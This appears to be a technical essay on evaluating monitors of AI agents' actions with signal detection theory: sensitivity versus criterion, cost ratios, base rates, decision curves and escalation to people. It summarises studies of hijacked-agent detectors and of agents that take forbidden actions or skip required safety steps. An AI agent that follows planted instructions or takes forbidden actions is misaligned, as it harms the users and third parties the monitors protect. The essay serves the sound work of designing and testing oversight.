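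| False-block rate | Hit rate, equal widths (d′ = 2) | Hit rate, uneven monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 66% |
| 16% | 84% | 86% |
| 50% | 98% | 94% |

An operator who can tolerate only a 1% false-block rate should prefer the uneven monitor, which catches nearly twice as many dangers at that rate, while one willing to accept 50% should prefer the other. The AUROC averages over all false-block rates, including those no operator would accept. The choice of cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how rare the dangers are, but the AUROC calculation includes neither.

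### What a stricter prompt changes

Many action monitors are language models that follow written instructions, so the easiest way to adjust one is to rewrite its prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested how such changes affect chat models. They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation. The prompts came in eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, or clarifying the user's intent. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority, an explicit one gave conditions for applying it, and the most explicit also included instructions for uncertain cases.

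Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm, the equivalent of a false block. Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated d′ and c for every combination of model, family and clarity. They then used partial η² to measure how much of the variation each factor explained, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
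|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Prompt clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Prompt family affected the criterion much more than it affected sensitivity. All 13 models refused more readily under "refuse" prompts than under "answer" prompts, and the average c fell from 0.553 to 0.302. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, that shift would raise the hit rate from about 74% to 82% and the false-block rate from about 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also made the models more willing to refuse, even though several of the most explicit prompts warned against needless refusal. The average d′ was 2.36 with vague prompts and 2.41 with the most explicit ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

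The choice of model affected d′ far more than any prompt did. The average d′ ranged from 0.98 for an older Llama-based reasoning model to 4.08 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Now suppose a developer "improves" an action monitor by telling it to block whenever it is in doubt. Before the change, it is the example monitor from earlier, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-block rate of 5%. Afterwards its hit rate is 95%, which looks like good progress because the miss rate has halved. If the false-block rate has meanwhile risen to 10%, the sensitivity is exactly what it was:

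$$z(90\%) - z(5\%) = z(95\%) - z(10\%) \approx 2.93$$

Only c has changed, from 0.18 to −0.18. Across the thousand actions, ten of which are dangerous, the monitor with the new prompt catches on average 0.5 more dangerous actions and makes 49.5 more false blocks. The operator may still prefer the new prompt if missing a dangerous action is bad enough. But if the monitor produces a risk score, the developer could probably have achieved much the same result by lowering the threshold for blocking. To show that the new prompt makes the monitor better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, the developer would have to measure the hit rate and false-block rate on the same actions with both prompts, and find a false-block rate below 10% at the new hit rate.

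The study supports this suspicion but doesn't prove it for action monitors. It tested only single chat requests, and Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether the pattern holds for agents, whose context includes tool outputs and a long history. The three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the ten open models, so Gemini's 4.08 is a rough estimate. The main pattern held when all the models were compared on the same 28 requests, though only eight of those were unsafe. A small language model classified the responses, and its labels matched a human rater's on 68.6% of a sample of 105.

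Another reservation is that the prompts stated general priorities and gave no facts about the case at hand. A prompt that lists which repositories belong to the company gives the monitor information it didn't have, which could well raise d′. I expect adding "these servers are ours" to a prompt to have a very different effect from adding "be stricter".

### Where the two numbers can mislead

The formulas break down when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. This happens often in safety tests, which tend to contain few dangers. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a case to each cell of the outcome table:

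$$\text{corrected hit rate} = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{\text{dangerous actions} + 1}$$

The same correction applies to the false-block rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work. It recommends this correction and also advises estimating sensitivity across several test items, because a single item contains so few errors.

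The correction makes the calculation possible, but it can badly distort the result when the test has many more actions of one kind than the other. In the example with ten dangerous and 990 harmless actions, allow-all has a corrected hit rate of 0.5/11 and a corrected false-block rate of 0.5/991. Its d′ is +1.6, as if it could tell the actions apart fairly well, while block-all gets −1.6. Both should be 0, as they would be if the test had equal numbers of dangerous and harmless actions. Evaluators should run both baselines through the same formula before trusting a d′ from a small test.

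Results near 100% are fragile even in a balanced test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models were always shown the reviews that revealed the error. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully the assistant had supposedly checked its work. As these accounts became more elaborate, the share of good recommendations that the models rejected rose from 39% to 60%, and overall accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The pooled d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68, and the criterion c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts shifted only the criterion.

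The models did become stricter, but d′ stayed stable only because of about four judgments out of 285. The models missed 1.4% of the flawed recommendations without an account and none with the most elaborate one, and when the detection rate is already this close to 100%, even a small gain raises z a great deal. With the same few misses in both conditions, d′ would have dropped to about 1.9. For one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-next-80b, the published rates and criteria imply that d′ fell from roughly 2.2 to 0.7, so the elaborate accounts seem to have made at least that model worse at telling flawed recommendations from sound ones, as well as stricter.

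The same experiment offers some evidence that giving a model more information helps when making it stricter doesn't. When Chen and colleagues labelled each review with the restaurant it described, Qwen's false rejections under the most elaborate account fell from 96% to 65%, which implies that its d′ rose back to about 2. Even without the labels, the accounts affected the two Claude models in the test much less.

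The assumption of equal widths causes a different error. When the uneven monitor from the AUROC example has a false-block rate of 1%, the standard formula gives it a d′ of 2.7. If its cut-off is lowered until it blocks 50% of harmless actions, the formula gives 1.6. The monitor can still tell actions apart as well as before, but the lower d′ makes it look much less sensitive. An evaluator can detect this error by measuring several points on the ROC curve, but not from a single pair of rates.

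Unequal widths seem to be common in language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small models answer trivia questions and used the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence that the answer was right. In all 42 combinations of model, question set and settings, this evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones, in some cases nearly twice as much. Answering trivia questions is very different from reviewing an agent's commands, but there is little reason to expect the widths to be much closer to equal in action monitors.

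Cacioli mainly asked whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, shifts a model's criterion without changing its sensitivity. Psychologists can shift a person's criterion by changing the rewards for hits and false alarms, which in theory leaves sensitivity unchanged, and Cacioli predicted that temperature would do the same to a language model. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, c moved as predicted, but the AUROC also rose by 0.071 to 0.146. Temperature had changed both the answers and the probabilities that served as evidence. The models hadn't become more knowledgeable, since they got fewer answers right at high temperatures (for one model, 33.6% instead of 59.2%).

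The effect might be weaker for an action monitor, because it judges a command that already exists. But a monitor that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict may reason differently at another temperature, so anyone comparing two prompts should keep the temperature fixed. Cacioli also tried a cautious prompt on two of the models. It barely moved the criterion and slightly reduced sensitivity, so a stricter prompt can also change d′.

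Finally, d′ depends on the test as much as on the overseer. In Gondil's experiment, sensitivity dropped by 40% to 75% on requests where the models' behaviour was inconsistent. An evaluator who fills the harmless half of a test with simple file listings will get a much higher d′ than one who uses authorised deletions, even with the same monitor. Values of d′ are comparable only if they come from the same actions, or at least from equally difficult ones.

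### The case for using the theory on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that nobody has yet turned "effective" into a standard that an auditor could test, and warn that without one a company could present almost any arrangement as compliant. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer is trained, but not that the overseer will notice when the system goes wrong. The paper's alternative is to watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors, which is more convincing but expensive.

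Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as the framework for such measurements. They argue that oversight can't reduce risk unless the overseer reliably detects errors. In their account, detection depends on sensitivity and "response bias", the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of evidence. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either.

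Separating the two problems is useful because they need different remedies. If a reviewer can't tell a dangerous command from a routine one, the company has to provide better information, more training or a different reviewer. If the reviewer can tell but approves too readily, new instructions or incentives may be enough. A count of missed errors alone doesn't distinguish these cases. The separation also has some experimental support. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that AI recommendations lowered people's evidence threshold in a word puzzle without significantly changing their d′ or their accuracy.

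The proposal has a drawback, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker acknowledge for unfair decisions. To count hits and false alarms, someone must first decide which decisions are unfair, and there are several competing standards of fairness. Vague requests to an agent, such as "sort out my email", cause the same problem. If two careful evaluators label the same deletion differently, the reviewer's d′ will depend on which of them labeled the test.

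## Setting the threshold from costs and base rates

An operator who knows how well a monitor distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones still has to choose its threshold. The best threshold depends on the costs of missed dangers and false blocks, and on the base rate of dangerous actions. These factors also determine whether using the monitor is better than having none.

### Expected cost per action

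Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of a miss and $C_{\text{block}}$ the cost of a false block. A share $b$ of the reviewed actions is dangerous, and an overseer with hit rate $h$ misses $1-h$ of those. The other $1-b$ are harmless, and the overseer blocks a share $f$ of them. The average cost per reviewed action is therefore

$$\text{expected cost} = b\,(1-h)\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-b)\,f\,C_{\text{block}}$$

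The unit of cost doesn't affect how overseers compare, so we can set the cost of a false block to 1. $C_{\text{miss}}$ then equals the cost ratio $R$, the number of false blocks that are as bad as one miss. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, suggest using such a ratio when the real costs are hard to quantify.

Block-all misses no dangerous actions but blocks every harmless one, so its cost is $1-b$. The cost of allow-all is $bR$. The table compares both policies with the example monitor, which has a hit rate of 90% and a false-block rate of 5%.

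| Base rate | Cost ratio | Block-all | Allow-all | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.525 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.150 |

When half of all actions are dangerous, blocking every action has a slightly lower expected loss than using a monitor that catches nine dangers in ten. If the weights on misses and false blocks stay unchanged but only 1% of actions are dangerous, blocking everything has about 17 times the monitor's expected loss. At 0.1%, the monitor's expected loss is five times that of allowing everything, and nearly all of it comes from false blocks. But if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, the monitor has a much lower expected loss than either alternative, even at 0.1%.

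### When blocking everything is the right policy

Setting the monitor's cost below that of each baseline gives the range in which it is worth using:

$$\frac{f}{h} \;<\; R\cdot\frac{b}{1-b} \;<\; \frac{1-f}{1-h}$$

The middle term is the cost ratio multiplied by the odds that an action is dangerous. If it falls below the range, allowing every action has a lower expected cost than using the monitor, and if it falls above the range, blocking every action does. For the example monitor, the range is 0.056 to 9.5.

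So block-all is the right policy when the middle term exceeds the upper limit of every monitor the operator could use. This can happen when dangers are common, such as when an attacker has taken control of the agent, or when a miss would be extremely bad. At a base rate of 1%, a miss would have to be as bad as about 940 false blocks before block-all beat the example monitor. Missing a command that deletes a company's only backup may be that bad, but missing a push to the wrong branch almost certainly isn't.

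On a test where half the cases are dangerous, the odds are 1, so the middle term equals the cost ratio, and block-all beats the monitor at any ratio above 9.5. An evaluator could choose a ratio of 10 in good faith, run such a test, and conclude that every action should be blocked. The mistake is taking the base rate from the test. A balanced test works well for measuring the hit rate and false-block rate, but the evaluator should use the base rate expected in deployment in the formula. Fixed weights cause the same problem. The weights in GuardedJoint amount to a cost ratio of 1.3 on a balanced test and 132 at a base rate of 1%.

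### The probability at which to block

Expected cost also gives a rule for single actions. Suppose the probability that a particular command is dangerous is $p$. Allowing it costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{block}}$. Blocking is at least as cheap when

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{miss}} + C_{\text{block}}} = \frac{1}{R+1}$$

If a missed danger and a false block are equally bad, the threshold for blocking a command is a 50% probability of harm. If a missed danger is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, so the operator should block a command that is 90% likely to be harmless. At 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%.

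The base rate doesn't appear in this rule because it is already part of $p$. A monitor is therefore easy to misuse if its developers calibrated its scores on a balanced test. A score of 50% on that test means that the evidence fits a dangerous action and a harmless one equally well. If only 1% of real actions are dangerous, the same evidence leaves the probability at 1%. The probability reaches 9.1% only when the score is about 91%, so an operator who applied the 9.1% threshold directly to the scores would block far too many actions.

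The rule also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) uses a fuller version that gives each of the four outcomes a cost. It compares the extra cost of a miss over a hit with the extra cost of a false alarm over a correct all-clear. In the paper's 1991 figures for lead poisoning, a missed case cost $6,159 and a detected case $4,361, a difference of $1,798. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct all-clear $63, a difference of $105. The ratio is therefore about 17:1, compared with 37:1 if correct decisions are treated as free. A similar correction applies to an agent that often reaches the same harmful result by another route after a block, because the block then prevents less than the full harm.

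### The best criterion

For a monitor that fits the equal-width bell curves of signal detection theory, the rule converts into a value of the criterion, c. Before the monitor looks at an action, the odds of danger are $b/(1-b)$. The evidence multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the dangerous curve at that point divided by the height of the harmless one. Blocking pays once the resulting odds reach $C_{\text{block}}/C_{\text{miss}}$, so at the best cut-off

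$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{(1-b)\,C_{\text{block}}}{b\,C_{\text{miss}}}$$

At a distance $x$ from the midpoint between the two curves, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is $d'x$. Therefore

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{(1-b)\,C_{\text{block}}}{b\,C_{\text{miss}}}\right]$$

The logarithm turns the effects of base rate and costs into a sum. People don't combine the two this way, however, according to NYU lecture slides that derive the same cut-off.

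The example monitor has a d′ of 2.93 and a c of 0.18. The next table shows the monitor with its cut-off at the best position for each of the four cases.

| Base rate | Cost ratio | Best c | Hit rate | False-block rate | Cost at best c | Cost at c = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | −0.79 | 99% | 25% | 0.19 | 0.525 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.78 | 75% | 1.2% | 0.037 | 0.060 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.57 | 46% | 0.12% | 0.0066 | 0.051 |
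| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0 | 93% | 7% | 0.14 | 0.15 |

With the right cut-off, the monitor beats block-all in the first case and allow-all in the third, where it had lost before. In the third case it does so while missing more than half of the dangers, so a ranking by hit rate would put this version near the bottom.

The best criterion may not be the most accurate one. Lynn and Barrett simulated a task in which half of the cases were targets and false alarms were penalized more than misses. A neutral criterion averaged 7.1 points per decision with 84% accuracy, while one that required stronger evidence to call a case a target averaged 7.5 points with 82% accuracy.

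In theory, a monitor with any sensitivity beats both baselines at the right cut-off, but the gain may be tiny. With a d′ of 1, a base rate of 1% and a cost ratio of 10:1, the best cut-off catches only 4% of dangers and saves about 1% of the cost of allow-all. Such an extreme cut-off also relies on the far tails of the curves, where a test has hardly any data. In practice, an operator with a monitor this weak has to choose between the baselines.

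Kaivanto and Steel use tuberculosis testing to show how strongly the base rate affects the best cut-off. They assume a test with a d′ of 1 and use a 1971 estimate that a missed case is as bad as 400 false alarms. At the assumed American prevalence of 0.05%, the best cut-off catches about 14% of cases and falsely flags 2% of healthy people. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where the prevalence is 0.87%, the best cut-off catches 96% of cases and falsely flags 78% of healthy people.

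The formula can also be used backwards, to find how bad a miss must be relative to a false block for a given cut-off to be best. For the example monitor, a cut-off of c = 0.18 is best at a base rate of 1% only if a miss is as bad as 58 false blocks, and at 0.1% only if it is as bad as 587. Kaivanto and Steel apply the same reasoning to the 5% significance level in science. They don't claim that the values they recover motivated anyone. Still, a company that accepted a vendor's default cut-off could check whether it agrees with the ratio the default implies.

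### Decision curves

Often nobody can name a single cost ratio. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) addresses this problem in medicine with a method that plots a test's value over a range of ratios. The method needs only the data used to evaluate the test.

The horizontal axis is the threshold probability $p_t$, the risk of disease at which a patient would just accept treatment. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He implicitly regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The vertical axis is net benefit. For $n$ reviewed actions, it is

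$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{hits}}{n} - \frac{\text{false blocks}}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The last fraction equals $1/R$, so at a ratio of 10:1 each false block cancels a tenth of a hit. Net benefit is the amount by which an overseer lowers expected cost compared with allow-all, measured in misses.

To draw the curve, the evaluator picks a threshold, counts the hits and false blocks, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this for other thresholds. Two more lines show the net benefit of treating all patients and treating none, which correspond to block-all and allow-all. The following table shows the results for the example monitor at a base rate of 1%, with net benefit in hits per thousand actions.

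| Threshold | Cost ratio | Block-all | Allow-all | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 5 | −188 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 9.1% | 10 | −89 | 0 | 4.05 |
| 1.0% | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.01 | 0 | 8.95 |

At 10:1, the monitor is worth as much as one that catches four of the ten dangers and makes no false blocks. It beats both baselines at every ratio between 5.5 and 940, which correspond to thresholds of 15.4% and 0.1%. The upper threshold is the monitor's precision, and the lower one is the share of dangerous actions among those it allows. At a higher threshold, the blocked actions aren't risky enough to justify blocking them, and at a lower one, the allowed actions are too risky to allow.

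The advantage of the method is that people who disagree about how bad a missed danger is compared with a false block may still agree on whether to use a monitor. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues analysed 740 men who were due for a biopsy, 192 of whom had cancer. Using their statistical model to choose whom to biopsy was better than biopsying everyone at thresholds above about 10%, and better than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%. They estimated that most men's thresholds lie between 10% and 40%, so the model was useful across that whole range.

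Researchers have applied the method to machine-learning classifiers too. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a study of screening for opioid misuse, covers thresholds from 5% to 50%, which correspond to ratios from 19:1 to 1:1. A curve for agent monitors would have to extend down to 0.1% or less. It would also need a realistic base rate, because when half the test cases are dangerous, blocking everything has a positive net benefit at any ratio above 1:1.

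A model can have a good AUROC and a poor decision curve. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing all of a model's predicted risks by ten. The ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same, but a doctor would tell a patient with a 40% risk that it was 4%, and the patient might refuse a biopsy. They also explain how to subtract a "test harm" for the burden of the test. For a monitor, that would be the time and compute each review takes.

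### Asking a person as a third choice

Escalating an action to a person also has a cost, because someone has to read the request while the agent waits. In 1970 Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If either error costs 1 and declining costs 0.2, the classifier declines when the probability of a given class is between 20% and 80%, and otherwise picks the more likely class.

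The same reasoning works with unequal costs. Let $C_{\text{ask}}$ be the cost of a question, and suppose for now that the person always answers correctly. Asking has a lower expected cost than allowing when $p > C_{\text{ask}}/C_{\text{miss}}$, and a lower expected cost than blocking when $p < 1 - C_{\text{ask}}/C_{\text{block}}$. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false block, and a question costs a fifth as much as a false block, the monitor should allow actions when $p$ is below 2%, block them when it is above 80%, and ask about the rest. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false block, the lower threshold falls to 0.02% but the upper one stays at 80%, so the monitor should ask about more actions but block no more than before.

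If the reviewer misses one dangerous action in five, each question also adds an expected cost of $0.2\,p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. At a 10:1 cost ratio, the monitor should then ask only when $p$ is between 2.5% and 27%, and block anything above that. The cost of a question should also include reviewer fatigue from frequent questions.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. One alternative is to choose two points on the ROC curve that minimise the total cost on test data. Another is to minimise the cost while capping the share of cases the classifier declines to decide. A cap suits a team whose only reviewer can handle, say, fifty cases a day.

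*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents a monitor with four verdicts: allow, warn, review and block. Yang designed it never to block a harmless action outright, so a false alarm leads only to a warning or a wait for a person. In a simulated replay of 45,000 actions, it blocked no harmless ones outright. The design is sensible when asking a person takes little time and effort, but that count excludes harmless actions held for review, and the expected loss depends on how many there were.

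### Costs written into the prompt

All of these rules need a probability that stays the same when the costs change. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models provide one. The study used 720 patches, or proposed code changes, for 360 problems reported in software projects. For each problem, one patch had passed a set of automated tests and one had failed. Four systems reviewed the patches: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5, and GPT-5.5 running in Codex.

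In the main comparison, each reviewer gave the probability that a patch would fail, then accepted or rejected it. One version of the prompt set the cost of accepting a failing patch and the cost of rejecting a working one at 1 each, with a rejection threshold of 50%. The other raised the cost of accepting a failing patch to 10 and lowered the threshold to 9.1%. Both versions included the same patch, surrounding code and warning signal from a separate model.

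The reported probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average when the penalty was raised, although a higher penalty should have changed only the decisions. Much of this movement was ordinary variation between runs. In a smaller experiment with repeated prompts, raising the penalty moved the probabilities only 2 to 7 points more than repeating the same prompt did, and the extra movement for DeepSeek could be due to chance.

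Kudum and colleagues then calculated the loss for each pair of patches. Rejecting both costs 1, because one of them is good.

| Reviewer | Its own decisions under the 10:1 prompt | Threshold applied in code to its 10:1 probabilities | Threshold applied in code to its equal-cost probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.550 | 2.400 | 1.130 |
| Grok | 1.365 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Mistral | 2.480 | 2.440 | 1.010 |
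| GPT-5.5/Codex | 3.740 | 3.530 | 1.080 |
| Reject-all | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four reviewers did worse than reject-all when they made the decisions themselves. GPT-5.5's loss of 3.740 implies that it accepted at least 27% of the failing patches, although the prompt told it to reject anything with a risk of about 9% or more. Given its stated probabilities, 96.8% of its decisions followed that rule, but the probabilities were too low. Three of the four reviewers gave lower risk estimates on average under the higher penalty, although an operator who wrote "ten times worse" into a prompt would expect the opposite. Mistral often repeated the threshold as its estimate, and did so in 37 of the 80 cases where the separate model had given no warning.

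Applying the costs in code to the equal-cost probabilities reduced every reviewer's loss, but none had a lower loss than rejecting every patch would give. The reviewers accepted at most 2.25% of the patches. Signal detection theory suggests that they could not have done much better. When asked only for the risk, GPT-5.5 ranked the two patches in a pair correctly 73.5% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9. At that sensitivity, if half of the patches fail and the cost ratio is 10:1, the best cut-off rejects about 98% of the good patches.

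In a software project where few patches fail, rejecting every patch can cost more than accepting them all. If 5% failed, rejecting every patch would cost 0.95 per patch and accepting every patch would cost 0.50. Kudum and colleagues say that comparisons with reject-all on their balanced test don't transfer directly to production.

They also tried asking for the risk without mentioning costs, combining the answer with the separate model's score, and applying the costs in code. With equal costs, this reduced the average loss by 0.07 per pair compared with the reviewer's calibrated score alone, and the system accepted 58% to 68% of the patches. At a cost ratio of 10:1, it accepted none. Moving the costs from the prompt into code had removed the extra losses caused by the prompt, but the risk estimates were still too weak to justify accepting any patch at that ratio.

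This is why evaluators should score risk and policy separately. A high loss alone doesn't show whether the monitor estimates risk badly, changes its estimates when the costs change, or uses the wrong threshold. An evaluator can present the same actions with different costs, check whether the probabilities change more than they do between identical runs, and compare them with actual outcomes. The policy can then be a line of code, and the evaluator can calculate its expected cost for any cost ratio and base rate. The base rate, unlike the costs, should affect the monitor's estimate. When the prompt gave a failure rate of 10% instead of 50%, all four reviewers lowered their estimates, by 9 to 24 points.

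### Who sets the cost ratio

No test can supply the cost ratio. The 400:1 ratio for tuberculosis came from asking doctors about their fees, self-esteem and reputation with colleagues, as well as the value to patients and society. *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that the ratio is subjective and differs between clinicians and patients.

With AI agents, misses and false blocks may harm people who have no contact with each other. A false block wastes a developer's time, while a miss may expose the data of customers who have never heard of the agent. If the ratio of harm from a miss to harm from a false block reflects only the developer's preferences, it will probably be too low. A company could reasonably set a minimum ratio to protect outsiders and let its teams choose higher ones.

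The ratio should also vary with the type of action. Deleting a file from a test folder and paying a new supplier should have different thresholds, even if the same monitor reviews both. An operator can estimate each ratio by adapting the question doctors ask about biopsies: how many harmless actions of this type would be worth holding up to stop one dangerous one?

The method is hard to apply to catastrophic harms. Suppose a miss is as bad as a million false blocks and one action in 100,000 is dangerous. The average harm per action, measured in false blocks, is then 10 for allow-all, 1.05 for the example monitor and 1.00 for block-all, so blocking everything is marginally the best of the three. But the threshold for blocking a single action is a one-in-a-million chance of danger, and no realistic test set could confirm that a monitor's probabilities are accurate at that level. It is more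 practical to identify the few commands that could do such harm and block them outright or send them all to a person, so that the rest of the agent's work isn't restricted because of them.

Operators have reason to assign a higher cost to a miss when the harm is irreversible. A user can run a wrongly blocked deletion later, but nobody can restore a deleted file that had no copy. Minimising expected cost also assumes that losses average out over many decisions, but a single loss would bankrupt some companies. Kaivanto and Steel note that nearly all applications of signal detection theory minimise expected cost, and only a few allow for attitudes to risk. An operator who can't rely on losses averaging out can instead set a maximum miss rate and minimise false blocks within that limit.

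Blocking an action can also be unsafe. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies steps that an agent must take to leave a system secure. In one of its training scenarios, an agent decrypts a backup of customers' financial records into a temporary file and has to delete that file before it finishes. A monitor that blocked the deletion because deletions look risky would leave the records exposed.

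Feng and colleagues also examined runs in which an agent's code passed its functional tests. With the model GLM-5.3, the agent omitted a required safety step in 56.92% of these runs and took a forbidden action in 30.00%. Another language model assigned these labels, and they didn't measure how often monitors block required steps. But the results suggest that omissions are a large source of harm, and a monitor that blocks required steps would add to them.

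Even a few such steps can change the calculation. Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 ordinary false blocks, and one harmless action in a hundred is a required step whose omission does as much harm as a miss. The average false block then does about 11 times as much harm as an ordinary one, and the effective cost ratio falls from 1,000:1 to 91:1. For a required step, a miss and a false block are equally harmful, so the monitor should block the step only if it is at least 50% likely to be dangerous.

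## Testing with rare dangers and difficult harmless actions

Most of the actions that a working agent proposes are harmless, though some of those look alarming. Test sets usually contain a far higher share of dangerous actions than this, and too few of the harmless ones that are hard for monitors to classify. An evaluator can correct for the excess of dangerous actions with arithmetic, but has to collect or write the missing harmless ones.

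### Precision at a low base rate

An overseer's precision follows from its hit rate $h$, its false-block rate $f$ and the base rate $b$. Out of all reviewed actions, a share $bh$ are dangerous actions that it blocks, and a share $(1-b)f$ are harmless actions that it blocks. Therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous and a monitor has a hit rate of 90%. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor blocks 90 of them. If its false-block rate is 5%, it also blocks 4,995 harmless actions, so its precision, the share of its blocks that stop something dangerous, is only about 2%. If its false-block rate is 0.4%, it blocks about 400 harmless actions, and its precision is 18%.

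| False-block rate | Precision, 50% dangerous | Precision, 1% dangerous | Precision, 0.1% dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.7% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.4% | 99.6% | 69.4% | 18.4% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.1% | 47.4% |

The three monitors in this table look almost equally good on a balanced test, but at a base rate of 0.1% the worst makes fifty times as many false blocks as the best. Catching more dangers hardly improves precision at that base rate. For a monitor with a false-block rate of 0.4%, catching every danger would raise precision only from 18.4% to 20.0%.

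The argument comes from intrusion detection, the use of software to find attackers in computer networks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) credits it to a 2000 paper by Axelsson, who pointed out that when attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate produces alerts that are mostly false. The monitor with a precision of 1.8% is still better than no monitor if a miss is at least as bad as 56 false blocks, but 55 out of every 56 alarms that a person has to answer will be false.

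### Reweighting a test set

A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads, such as an email. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in the test sets that also included normal cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

They then ran detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions. These detectors read the record of a finished session and flag it for an analyst, so they can't block anything, but the arithmetic is the same. One was a simple statistical model that used the tools the agent had called and features such as session length. It had an AUROC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.879. At a threshold fixed in advance on training data, it flagged 77.1% of the 831 attacked sessions and 19.2% of the 825 harmless ones.

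Within that test, about 80% of the flagged sessions were attacks. To find the precision at a base rate of 2%, Abbasi and colleagues put the two measured rates into the formula above with $b$ = 0.02:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.771}{0.02 \times 0.771 + 0.98 \times 0.192} \approx 0.076$$

When 2% of sessions are attacks, this detector raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The calculation is equivalent to giving the 831 attacked sessions a combined weight of 2% and the 825 harmless ones a combined weight of 98%. An evaluator could instead discard attacks until they made up only 2% of the sessions, but that would leave about 17 attacks. An earlier version of the study did this, and the interval for this detector was 2.46 times as wide. Reweighting uses every case, and it works for base rates that no test set of this size could reproduce. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same detector has a precision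 of 0.4%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the same correction to a harder task. A monitor sees only the opening steps of an agent's run, before anything openly unethical has happened, and has to predict whether the run will end in an unethical act. The benchmark's 1,000 runs pair each ethical run with an unethical one, but the paper also reports precision at a base rate of 8%. No model met both of what the paper calls lenient requirements, a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%. Google's Gemma3-27B missed 13.9% of the unethical runs but had a precision of 34.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 30.8%.

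The correction can change which version of a model looks better. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B got a lower F1 on the balanced test when it reasoned before answering (0.627 instead of 0.727), and the paper treats this as a loss of performance. At the 8% base rate, reasoning raised its precision from 44.5% to 82.8% and its miss rate from 31.8% to 44.5%. An operator whose reviewers are overloaded might well prefer the reasoning version, because a smaller share of its flags are false.

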